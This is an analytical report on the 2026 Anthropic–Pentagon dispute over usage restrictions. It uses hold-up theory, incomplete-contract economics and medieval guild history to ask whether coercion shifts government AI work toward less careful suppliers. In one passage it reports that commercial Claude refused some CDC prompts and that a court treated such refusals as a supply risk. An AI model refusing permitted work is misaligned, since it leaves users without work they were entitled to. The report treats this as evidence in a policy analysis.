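# State coercion and whether safety-focused AI firms will work with governments

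## The question and the terms it needs

Anthropic is an American company that makes and sells Claude, a family of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. One of its customers was the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon included usage restrictions, which are clauses that forbid certain uses of a supplier's model. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to replace them with an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the company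 be designated a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain government systems and contracts. Semafor reported that hours later a rival firm, OpenAI, struck a deal with the Pentagon and urged other AI companies to follow.

Observers have drawn two different warnings from this. In *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the technology lobby group TechNet and three other trade associations told a federal appeals court that companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. They worry that firms will leave the market. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* warns instead that other companies may face the same choice as Anthropic and loosen their policies to keep the government's business. Anyone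 who wants to prevent the harm has to know which is happening, because a measure that keeps firms in the market does not by itself change the terms they accept.

### What counts as coercion

A government that cannot get the terms it wants from a firm has three options: it can decline to buy, compel the firm to supply anyway, or punish the firm in business unrelated to the contract.

Hegseth raised all three at a single meeting with Anthropic on February 24, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He also said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from partnering with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He warned that he might instead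 invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That Cold War law lets the government direct private firms to supply what national defense needs.

A government that declines to buy from a firm is not coercing it, because the firm loses a sale that nobody owed it and ends up where it would have been if it had never bid. Even Anthropic's chief executive accepted this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative" and offered to help move the work to another provider. Usage restrictions are ordinary commercial terms, as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out, and a buyer who dislikes a contract can look for a better one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban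 on AI Tool* quotes the judge in California as saying in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude."

Punishment leaves the firm worse off than if it had never dealt with the government. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of measures, which also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it, could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Read literally, that bar would have covered Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, and Chatham House noted that an AI company can hardly do without their services. Justice Department lawyers later told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The announcement still led one Anthropic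 partner to switch to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers to contact the company with doubts.

Coercion here means threatening a firm with losses beyond the disputed contract, or compelling it to supply. Compulsion removes the firm's option to refuse. The government only threatened compulsion in this case, but the threat counts as coercion because the firm takes it into account when it sets its terms.

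This leaves out something firms may well feel as pressure. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to include the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes federal rules in development that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A firm that wants the work must then accept the term. That is a hard bargain, but a firm that refuses it keeps all its other business.

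Calling a measure coercion does not settle whether it was lawful, and the courts disagree about that. The district court found that the government had gone beyond its powers as a customer to make a public example of Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the company's exclusion under a separate statute, as a response to its refusal of "a contract term that the Department deemed essential." Anthropic has petitioned the full court to rehear the case, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to do so. The exclusion meets the definition of coercion whoever wins, because it also shuts Anthropic out of subcontracts on other firms' Pentagon work. This is a close case of coercion, though, and someone who thinks a buyer may keep an unwanted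 product out of its whole supply chain will find the definition too broad.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that coercion moves government AI work toward firms that care less about safety. It is a chain, and it fails if any one link does:

1. Coercion makes government work costlier for firms with usage restrictions.
2. Those firms leave government work, or never enter it.
3. The firms that replace them are less safety-minded.

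The link about cost holds only if firms with restrictions bear more of the risk from coercion than firms without them. TechNet and its allies wrote that the Pentagon had brought "a new and unbounded risk into every company's calculus." If that risk were the same for every company, they might all raise their prices or lose interest together, and the mix of suppliers need not change. Firms with restrictions can be expected to bear more of it, because a firm with no restrictions has nothing to refuse. But the district court found that the government punished Anthropic chiefly for criticizing it in public, and read one government filing as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on the last day. If officials do behave that way, dropping a restriction gives a firm little protection, and leaving starts to look better than yielding.

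The link about exit holds only if firms act on the higher cost. TechNet offered the appeals court a forecast, which came from groups that wanted the judges to set the designation aside and named no company that had left. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic while Amodei was stating a "strong preference" for continuing to serve, so its removal is not evidence of whether coercion makes firms quit. That depends on what other companies choose after watching. Companies that never enter are even harder to count, because firms seldom announce a decision not to bid.

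Firms might instead yield and stay, or lose one part of the government as a customer and keep working with others. For example, according to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April 2026, although the NSA is itself part of the Pentagon. Or little might change. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, and they cited press reports of trouble removing Claude from critical systems.

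Replacing a supplier does not have to bring in a new one, either. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that, along with Anthropic, the Pentagon was giving agreements to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those three other firms were suppliers before the dispute began. In such a market, each firm's share of the work can change, and a list of approved vendors does not show those shares.

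### Who does the work, and on what terms

Suppose a government buys $100 million of AI work a year from two firms. Firm A does $60 million of it under a contract that forbids domestic surveillance. Firm B does the other $40 million with no restrictions. The government then threatens Firm A with losses across its whole business.

If A leaves and B takes over its work, the result is a composition effect, meaning that different firms do government work. If A drops the restriction and keeps its $60 million, the result is a terms effect, meaning that the same firms do the work on different conditions.

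| | Before the threat | Composition effect | Terms effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by A | $60m | $0 | $60m |
| Work done by B | $40m | $100m | $40m |
| Work under the restriction | $60m | $0 | $0 |

Restricted work falls to zero in both cases, so the two effects cannot be told apart by counting restrictive contracts. It is worse when A leaves, because the government then also loses whatever else A does to limit harm, such as the way it trains and tests its models, or engineers who will tell an official that a system is not ready.

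Google's history has some of each. Toh and Mullins recount that in 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to generate targets and other battlefield intelligence, after thousands of its employees protested, and that the data analytics company Palantir quickly took over the contract. That was a change in composition, though the pressure came from Google's staff, not the government. By February 2026 Google was a Pentagon supplier again, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions* reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all adjusted their terms to allow "any lawful purpose."

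That looks like a change in terms, but its cause is unclear because the three firms agreed before the government punished Anthropic. They may have expected the punishment. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, quotes a senior defense official who said, more than a week before the deadline, that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price." Or the firms may have agreed only because they wanted Pentagon contracts, in which case the terms loosened without coercion.

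### Which firms count as safety-minded

A safety-minded supplier is a firm that makes sacrifices to limit harm from its models. Reputation is a poor guide to whether a firm does this. Duffy calls Anthropic "arguably America's most safety-conscious frontier company," but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had also positioned itself that way, which is partly marketing. Four indicators are easier to check: whether the firm publishes a safety framework (a document that sets out which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them), whether it submits its models to outside testing, whether its contracts restrict how customers use the models, and its record of incidents.

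A firm shows that a commitment is more than a slogan by accepting losses to keep it, though those losses can be hard to measure. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents Anthropic's refusal, and the loss of federal revenue that followed, as the test of its safety framework and published disclosures. It also notes that Claude rose to the top of the App Store as OpenAI took the Pentagon deal, so consumer revenue may have offset some of the loss.

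Using usage restrictions as an indicator of safety-mindedness could also make the claim circular. Any firm that accepts "any lawful use" would be less safety-minded by definition, so the link that replacement firms are less safety-minded would be true before anyone had examined them. A fair test would compare the old and new suppliers on their frameworks, outside testing and incidents, without counting the disputed restrictions.

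Counting firms' restrictions doesn't show which firm is more careful, because the strength of restrictions depends on the rules and enforcement behind them. OpenAI announced three red lines for its Pentagon contract, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had insisted on two. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that readers who had studied national security law concluded that existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of those rules at any time. Anthropic's restrictions also had limits. They allowed offensive cyber operations, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

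The remaining indicators can also disagree. A framework records what a firm promises, while an incident record shows what went wrong, and a firm that discloses its failures will look worse on the second than a firm that hides them. Outside tests reveal only what the testers look for. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each Claude model before deployment, but a model can pass a security test and still be too unreliable to choose targets. Even a single event can count both ways, because a safeguard that works as its maker intended may be a product failure for the customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The district court treated this as a problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. The D.C. Circuit, however, counted cases where built-in restrictions had stopped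 government users as support for the Pentagon's finding of risk.

Theory can identify the conditions under which a threatened firm leaves or yields, experiments can test whether people behave as the theory predicts, and historical cases can show how often technology firms have quit government work or gone along. The Anthropic dispute is the closest evidence, but nobody can observe what Google, OpenAI and xAI would have signed if the Pentagon had simply let Anthropic's contract lapse.

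## Hold-up theory applied to a government and an AI supplier

Hold-up occurs when one party to a deal later uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why some companies buy their suppliers while others sign contracts with them. The theory also shows how a threat can keep a firm from investing in government work even if the government never carries it out.

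### How a sunk investment weakens a bargainer

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the hold-up problem with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day in fixed costs, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to almost $3,500, and the owner still does better by accepting than by leaving. The $2,000 difference is an appropriable quasi rent, meaning earnings above what the next-best user would pay, which the current user can take without losing the service.

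The press owner's spending on the press is a relationship-specific investment, meaning that it is worth much more with one partner than with any other. This can happen without a monopoly. There may be dozens of publishers and press owners on the day of the deal, because the owner becomes vulnerable only after installing the press. The publisher is also vulnerable, since a newspaper publisher who has to print tonight cannot wait for another press, and the owner can allege breakdowns and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues noted that newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not, because books are less urgent and can be printed on presses all over the country.

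Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, based his account of contracts on two assumptions about people: opportunism, the readiness to mislead a partner or break a promise when it benefits them, and bounded rationality, the limit on what they can foresee and work out. The hold-up problem requires both, because a vague contract would do no harm if people always kept to the spirit of a deal, and people who could foresee everything could write a contract with no gaps to exploit. Almost every real contract is an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not settle what happens in every future circumstance.

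Even a clear contract protects less than it seems to. The press owner's threat to remove the press is credible, even though removing it would be illegal, because the publisher loses money every day the lawsuit lasts. Firms that expect such threats pay for standby equipment they would not otherwise need, or invest in less specialized assets. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues called the problem's relevance to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious." A government can break a deal like anyone else, but it can also change the rules under which the other side would seek a remedy.

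### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Suppose a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book under a contract that does not mention a second printing. If the publisher later wants one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, called this a residual right of control. The owner of an asset keeps every right over it that the contract has not given away. Rights listed in the contract are called specific rights.

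In these terms, a usage restriction is a specific right that an AI supplier keeps, and an "any lawful use" term gives the buyer every right over use that the law allows. Neither clause necessarily covers how the supplier trains the next version, when it retires the old one, or which requests the model refuses. Unless the contract also covers these matters, whoever controls the model decides them. The Pentagon can therefore get the permitted uses it wants and still depend on its supplier for much else.

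Grossman and Hart modeled a relationship with two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract and make investments that the contract cannot specify. At the second, the circumstances become clear and the managers bargain over what to do. Each receives a disagreement payoff, which is what that manager would get if bargaining failed, plus half the gain from agreeing. Bargaining uses no resources and always ends in the best available decision. The investments are still inefficient, because when choosing them each manager gives half the weight to the disagreement payoff, even though bargaining never fails.

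Control over an asset also determines how many people share the gains from an investment. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore 1990) gives the example of a yacht's chef who could spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, anyone can replace the skipper, so the chef splits the 240 only with the customer, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. An AI supplier that can reach classified users only through one cloud company's data centers is in much the same position as the chef on the skipper's yacht.

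### A threat can work without anyone carrying it out

Suppose a supplier can spend 40 on a secure version of its model for the government. The finished version will be worth 100 to the government and 10 to anyone else. The two sides cannot fix the terms in advance, so they bargain once it exists and split the gain equally. If the talks fail, the supplier is left with 10 and the government with nothing. The supplier therefore gets:

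10 + (100 − 10)/2 = 55

The supplier spends 40 to get 55, so it goes ahead. If the cost had been 60, it would have refused, even though the project would have produced something worth 100. This is ordinary hold-up, and it involves no threats.

Now let the government threaten to inflict losses of 40 on the supplier's other business if the talks fail. The supplier's disagreement payoff drops from 10 to −30, and its share becomes:

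−30 + (100 + 30)/2 = 35

The supplier will not spend 40 to get 35, so it does not build the secure version. Each dollar of threatened penalty reduces what it gets from the bargain by 50 cents, and with these numbers any threat above 30 stops the investment.

A supplier that has already spent the 40, by contrast, accepts the 35, because refusing would leave it with −30. The threat looks successful to an official dealing with such a supplier. The harm comes later and is harder to see, because it consists of secure versions that no firm builds. Hold-up theory therefore suggests a terms effect among firms that have already invested and a possible composition effect among firms that have not.

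The example assumes that a firm can escape the penalty by staying out of government work. If the government would also punish firms that refuse to build, the supplier would lose 5 by building and 40 by not building, so it would build. The threat therefore drives firms away from government work only if it is limited to existing suppliers. The Defense Production Act is closer to a threat against all firms, because the government can use it against a firm that never bid.

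The threat also works only if the supplier believes it. Once talks have failed, punishing the supplier does not get the government the model, and it may be expensive. If punishing would cost the government 10, the supplier's share rises to −30 + (100 + 30 + 10)/2 = 40, which is just enough to break even. An official may still want to punish the supplier to impress others, but whether that works depends on how those firms react.

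A more serious problem is that the two sides in this model always reach a deal, because they know each other's figures and there is always a gain to share. Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach one. Anthropic may have valued its last two restrictions more than the Pentagon valued removing them, which would have left no gain to share, or one side may have misjudged how far the other would go. Either way, the theory better explains why a firm might hold back from investing than why a particular negotiation failed.

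### How well an AI supplier fits the theory

Much of what an AI company sells is not specific to any customer. The model that writes software for a bank can also summarize reports for an agency. Suppose that serving the government takes only 2 of extra spending, and that the supplier gets nothing from this work if the talks fail. If the two sides split the 100 that the deal is worth equally, the supplier gets 50. If the government threatens to make the supplier lose 40 when talks fail, the supplier's share falls to −40 + (100 + 40)/2 = 30. This is still far more than 2, so the firm keeps selling, and modest threats should not drive away vendors of off-the-shelf models.

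Hold-up theory fits classified work better, because security clearances for staff, a version of the model that runs on secret networks, and the labor of connecting the model to an agency's own software are all worth much less to other customers. The court record is the place to check how much Anthropic invested in these.

The larger hostage may be the supplier's commercial revenue. By Anthropic's estimate, the government's measures could cost it many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Suppose a contract is worth 100 and the threatened penalty is 1,000:

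−1,000 + (100 + 1,000)/2 = −450

To avoid the penalty, the supplier would hand over the product and another 450, or give up something it values as highly, such as a usage restriction. This is not hold-up as Klein and colleagues defined it, because the exposed asset is the firm's whole business and not something it built for the buyer. The arithmetic is the same, though, and it applies even if the supplier has invested almost nothing in government work. If staying out of government work is safe, a firm with large commercial sales and a small government contract has an obvious reason to do so. A very large firm may be harder to punish, however, if the government also depends on its other products.

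A supplier can also suffer commercial losses before the government punishes it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at an AI company, explores this in a thought experiment that starts from the Anthropic dispute. The leading AI companies have promised to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, on the assumption that they can keep raising money. In the scenario, before the government seizes anything, investors start to worry that it may take the company's technology, fundraising gets harder, and business customers look elsewhere. The events are invented, so they are not evidence that a threat would do this much damage.

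The same post points out that a seized printing press keeps printing, whereas a model that the government obtains by force falls behind its competitors within months. To stay current, the government needs next year's model, and compulsion is a poor way to get it because the researchers who would build it can slow down or take jobs elsewhere. Their effort is like the manager's effort in Grossman and Hart's theory, an investment that no contract can specify.

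### Suppliers can hold up governments too

The same calculation applies with the parties reversed. Suppose an agency is considering spending 40 on new software and training to rebuild its operations around one company's model. The result would be worth 100 with that model and 10 with a substitute. If the agency and the supplier split the gain equally, the agency gets 10 + (100 − 10)/2 = 55, which is more than 40, so it goes ahead. But if the supplier could cut off service in the middle of an operation and do 40 of damage, the agency's disagreement payoff would be 10 − 40 = −30. Its share would fall to 35, which is less than 40, so it would not rebuild.

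A supplier that refuses a new use on principle leaves the agency just as stuck as one that asks for more money. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, imagined an extreme case in which a government sold its nuclear weapons to a private company. No contract could cover every emergency, so the company could withhold the weapons in a crisis until the government paid a huge sum. They used the example to explain why nobody seriously proposes to privatize the armed forces. The court record shows that the Pentagon has expressed a milder version of this fear about Claude.

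An agency can protect itself without punishing anyone by keeping a second supplier. If the second supplier's model would be worth 60 to the agency instead of 10, and it can switch without a breakdown, the agency's share rises to 60 + (100 − 60)/2 = 80. A publisher worried about hold-up keeps standby equipment for the same reason. A second supplier costs money, but the Pentagon already had other AI suppliers when the dispute began, so it had paid for some of this protection.

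A defender of coercion could reply that punishment merely balances the supplier's power to walk away. The numbers give this some support. Return to the supplier that could spend 40 on a secure version and that faces a threatened penalty of 40. If it could do 40 of damage to the government by withdrawing, its share would be:

−30 + (100 + 30 + 40)/2 = 55

The supplier then gets the same payoff as when neither side could threaten the other, so it invests again. But this depends on the two threats being about equal, and if talks break down, both sides can get hurt. In the Anthropic case, the threats do not look equal. Amodei's offer to help with a handover would have limited the damage to the Pentagon, while the measures against his company reached far beyond the contract.

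### Could a cleverer contract solve the problem?

The hold-up argument depends on contracts being incomplete. Economists usually explain this by saying that the parties cannot describe in advance every feature of the product they will want. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that they don't have to. A firm that can decide whether to spend 40 must already have some idea of what it might earn, so the two sides can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

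It is hard to get everyone to report the payoffs honestly. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, described a scheme in which each side announces a figure and the other may challenge it. Suppose the secure model is worth 100 to the government, but the government claims it is worth only 60, hoping for a lower price. The supplier challenges the claim, and the government pays a fine. The supplier then offers the government the choice of buying the model for 80 or taking nothing and paying nothing. The government buys it, which exposes the lie, because a buyer who valued the model at 60 would have taken nothing. If the government was honest, the supplier pays twice the fine for making a false challenge.

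Both sides tell the truth because they expect to lose money by lying. The contract can then tie the price to the announced value, so the supplier earns the full return on any improvement it makes. Even the project that cost 60 now goes ahead, because each side gains 20 at a price of 80.

These schemes are vulnerable to renegotiation. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already concluded that the parties' freedom to replace a contract with a new one severely limits schemes for revising its terms. In Maskin's scheme, the double fine cannot go to the government, because the government would then turn down the model at 80 to make a justified challenge fail and collect the money. The fine therefore has to go to an outsider. But when it falls due, both sides would rather split the money than give it away, so the government again has a reason to make the challenge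 fail. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with their own model, and Maskin acknowledged that such schemes achieve nothing in it.

Maskin and Tirole got around this as well, by replacing the fine with a gamble. After a failed challenge, a coin toss decides whether the challenger pays the other side a large sum or receives one. The gamble is worth nothing on average to the other side, so that side has no reason to make a challenge fail. A challenger who dislikes risk will still want to avoid the gamble. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored* quotes the economist Luigi Zingales as saying that Hart, at age 60, "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat" over the foundations of his theory. Maskin and Tirole nonetheless accepted that the costs of writing contracts matter in practice, and Maskin suggested that the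 limits of human foresight might explain incomplete contracts better.

The contract looks much less useful when one party is a government. The gamble disciplines both sides only if both dislike risk, and a coin toss that would frighten an AI company matters little to a buyer with the Pentagon's budget. The parties also have to assign probabilities to their future payoffs, which is hard when the models change every few months. Most importantly, the penalty the supplier fears comes from outside the contract. Even a perfect formula for the price of a secure model would not stop an official from telling other companies to drop the supplier. Maskin and Tirole's argument shows that ordinary hold-up may be avoidable in principle, but it offers little help to a supplier worried about coercion.

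### Why safety suffers when nobody can write it down

An incomplete contract also affects how carefully a supplier works. Hart and colleagues studied a contractor who can put effort into cutting costs, which they called *e*, and into improving quality, which they called *i*. Cutting costs saves the contractor *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by *b*(*e*). Improving quality brings a net benefit of *β*(*i*). None of this is in the contract. For society as a whole, the best choice satisfies:

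c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

In words, the last dollar's worth of effort should bring a dollar of benefit after subtracting any damage to quality. A private contractor chooses differently:

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The first equation no longer includes the damage to quality, because the buyer bears it. The second includes a half because the contractor has to bargain for payment for an improvement and gets only half its value. So the contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. Suppose a supplier could skip a round of safety testing, which would take 2 of effort to arrange, save it 10, and do 9 of harm to the buyer. It would skip the tests, although the two sides together would lose 1. If better testing would cost 6 and be worth 10, the supplier would receive only 5 for it, so it would not do it.

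Their main application was to private prisons. ESMOR, a private company, won a contract to run an immigration detention center in New Jersey by underbidding a competitor. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but ESMOR stayed within those terms while hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke the contract by giving guards too little training. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

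AI safety poses a similar problem. An agency can require a model to stay online, meet a security standard and score well on a given test, but it cannot easily specify how hard the supplier must look for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Hart and colleagues thought that private firms should make weapons, however, because a buyer can set clear performance requirements and because innovation matters so much. An agency can treat an AI model the same way if it can test the model in realistic conditions. Competition can also help, but only if customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues thought it would work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. A government buying AI is often more like the patient.

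Their model assumes that the damage from cutting a cost never exceeds the saving, and a serious AI failure could easily break that assumption. It also assumes at first that officials want what is best for the public, and considers corrupt officials later. Assuming this is reasonable for reliability, since an agency does not want an AI system that picks the wrong target. It works less well for a ban on mass surveillance, which protects people from the buyer. The buyer may be glad to see the ban disappear, and the people it protects take no part in the negotiation.

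A threat of a fixed size does not change the supplier's half share of the gain from an improvement, so a firm that stays has no new reason to skimp. But the threat can change which firms find the work worthwhile. Suppose a careful firm spends 40 on the secure model, including 10 on safety work that the government will not pay extra for, while a less careful rival skips that work and spends 30. If each firm expects 55, both are willing to build. If both face the same threat and expect only 35, the careful firm would lose 5, so it stays away, while its rival would still make 5. The mix of suppliers can shift toward less careful firms even if the government threatens every firm equally. Hard bargaining over the price could have the same effect without any coercion.

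## How punishing one supplier changes the choices of the others

When a government punishes one supplier, the others see what could happen to them if they refuse its demands. Each then has to decide whether to do government work and, if so, whether to keep its own restrictions. Firms that face the same threat can decide differently because some have more to lose than others.

### A model of entry

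A firm earns a margin *m* from government work. With probability *p*, the government later demands that it drop its usage restrictions. The firm can then yield, which costs it *c*, or refuse, which costs it *L*. It chooses whichever is cheaper, so before entering it expects to earn:

m − p × min(c, L)

Here min(c, L) means the smaller of the two costs. The firm enters if the result is above zero.

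A firm's loss from yielding, *c*, includes the value its leaders place on the restrictions and any customers or staff who would leave if it dropped them. Fortune (2026) reported that at least one OpenAI employee, head of hardware and robotics Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the Pentagon controversy. For a firm that never had restrictions, *c* is zero.

In an example with three firms, each has a margin of 20 and a 50% chance of facing the government's demand. If a firm refuses and the government only ends its contract, the firm loses 10, the part of its margin it has not yet earned. If the government also attacks the firm's other business, refusing costs the firm 60.

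| | Cost of yielding | Expected payoff if refusing costs 10 | Expected payoff if refusing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict firm | 100 | 15 | −10 |
| Middle firm | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Firm with no restrictions | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If a firm that refuses the demand loses only the contract, all three firms enter, and the strict and middle firms would both refuse. If a firm that refuses loses 60, the strict firm expects a payoff of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 and stays out, which is a composition effect. The middle firm still enters but would now yield, because it would lose 30 by yielding and 60 by refusing. This is a terms effect. The firm with no restrictions is unaffected.

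As the penalty grows, the terms effect appears first. The middle firm prefers to yield once refusing costs more than 30, while the strict firm stays in until refusing costs more than 40. At 35, the list of suppliers would be unchanged, but one of them would now be willing to give up its restrictions.

The strict firm's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the demand is. At a probability of 10%, it would expect to earn 14 even with the full penalty, so it would enter. It stays out only if it puts the chance above one in three. Punishing one supplier can therefore drive out others without any change in the law, by convincing them that the risk is higher than they thought. A strict firm that entered when the risk looked small can still face the demand, as may have happened to Anthropic.

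The district court's findings cast doubt on the model's assumption that a firm can avoid punishment by yielding. If the middle firm would suffer the extra penalty of 50 even after yielding, it would lose 80 by yielding and expect to lose 10 by refusing. It would therefore refuse and stay out along with the strict firm.

The remaining firms may have little reason to protest when a rival leaves. If the other two share the strict firm's work equally, each one's margin rises from 20 to 30. The middle firm then expects 30 − 15 = 15, the same as before the government threatened anyone. The firm with no restrictions expects 30, so it gains from the threat. However, TechNet and other trade groups did protest on behalf of the industry, which suggests some companies feared becoming the next target more than they welcomed the extra business.

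### When the strict firm enters anyway

As in the hold-up example, staying out protects the strict firm only if the government leaves outsiders alone. Suppose the government makes the same demand of firms without contracts. An outsider that refuses loses 50 instead of 60, because it has no contract to lose. If outsiders and suppliers are equally likely to face the demand, the strict firm expects to lose 25 by staying out and 10 by entering, so it enters. It would enter whenever an outsider's chance of facing the demand was above 20%. A government that threatened every firm could therefore keep its strict suppliers, though they would work at an expected loss.

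A better product can have the same effect. If the strict firm's model is good enough to earn a margin of 35, the firm expects a profit of 5 and enters despite the threat.

If no rival's model is adequate, the government bears the loss from its own threat. To bring the strict firm back, it must raise the firm's margin from 20 to more than 30, which means paying more than 10 extra for the same product. Otherwise it must do without the firm's model, and an agency for which that model is worth 50 more than the next best one loses that 50. The official who made the threat may not mind, because the loss may fall on a different part of the government.

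### Why one merchant could not restrain a ruler

So far, this report has treated each firm as deciding alone. Medieval merchants faced rulers who might rob them or leave them unprotected, and they sometimes responded collectively. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif (2006) explains why they had to act together, using a theory he developed with the economists Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast in the 1990s.

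A ruler wanted foreign merchants to come because he could tax their trade. But protecting them cost money, and once they had arrived he could leave them unprotected or seize their goods. A cheated merchant could refuse to return, but this threat was weak because, when trade was at its most valuable volume, losing one merchant barely reduced its total value.

A ruler can gain by cheating one merchant if the others keep trading. In an invented example, ten merchants bring a city trade worth 100 a year, and nine would bring 99 because they sell much the same goods. The ruler collects 20% of the trade's value in taxes, spends half of that revenue on protection, and values all future income at five times one year's income. Leaving one merchant unprotected saves him 1. If only that merchant stops coming, he loses 0.1 a year, or 0.5 in all, so cheating pays. If all ten stop coming, he loses 10 a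 year, or 50 in all, which is far more than he saved.

Keeping all ten merchants away is hard. During a boycott, a merchant who sneaks back and trades alone is worth 1.9 a year to the ruler, after the cost of protection. The ruler therefore has good reason to treat this merchant well, and other merchants can see that. Greif argues that this is why merchants needed guilds, which could announce a boycott and punish members who broke it, for instance by shutting them out of trade at home.

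The German merchants in Bruges were slow to learn that they had to act together. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg, and after two years of talks Bruges made a new agreement with them. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organized, but ignored its promises to the Germans, whose local association had no control over German merchants elsewhere. The German towns got better at acting together, and their boycott from 1307 to 1309 forced Bruges to keep its promises. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to try to split the Germans. Cologne refused, and Bruges settled two years later.

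Other economists doubt that guilds worked this way. Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, point out that most international trading centers had at least half a dozen competing foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Dessí and Ogilvie argue that rulers supported guilds mainly because they made local trade easier to tax, and gave them monopolies in return.

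Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, accept that boycotts could work but doubt that guilds sustained them by punishing members. The German towns expelled Bremen in 1284 for refusing to join an embargo against Norway, and Bremen's merchants traded successfully on their own for the next 74 years. Von der Fehr and Harbord think boycotts held because the guilds demanded compensation before they would resume trade. In their model, that demand makes it profitable for the ruler to cheat anyone who breaks the boycott and then settle with the guild, so no merchant gains by breaking it.

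The Pentagon has only a few suppliers of advanced AI, so losing one matters more to it than losing one merchant mattered to Bruges. But those suppliers are more like the Pisans and the Genoese than like members of a single guild. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, employees of the two companies wrote an open letter urging them to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

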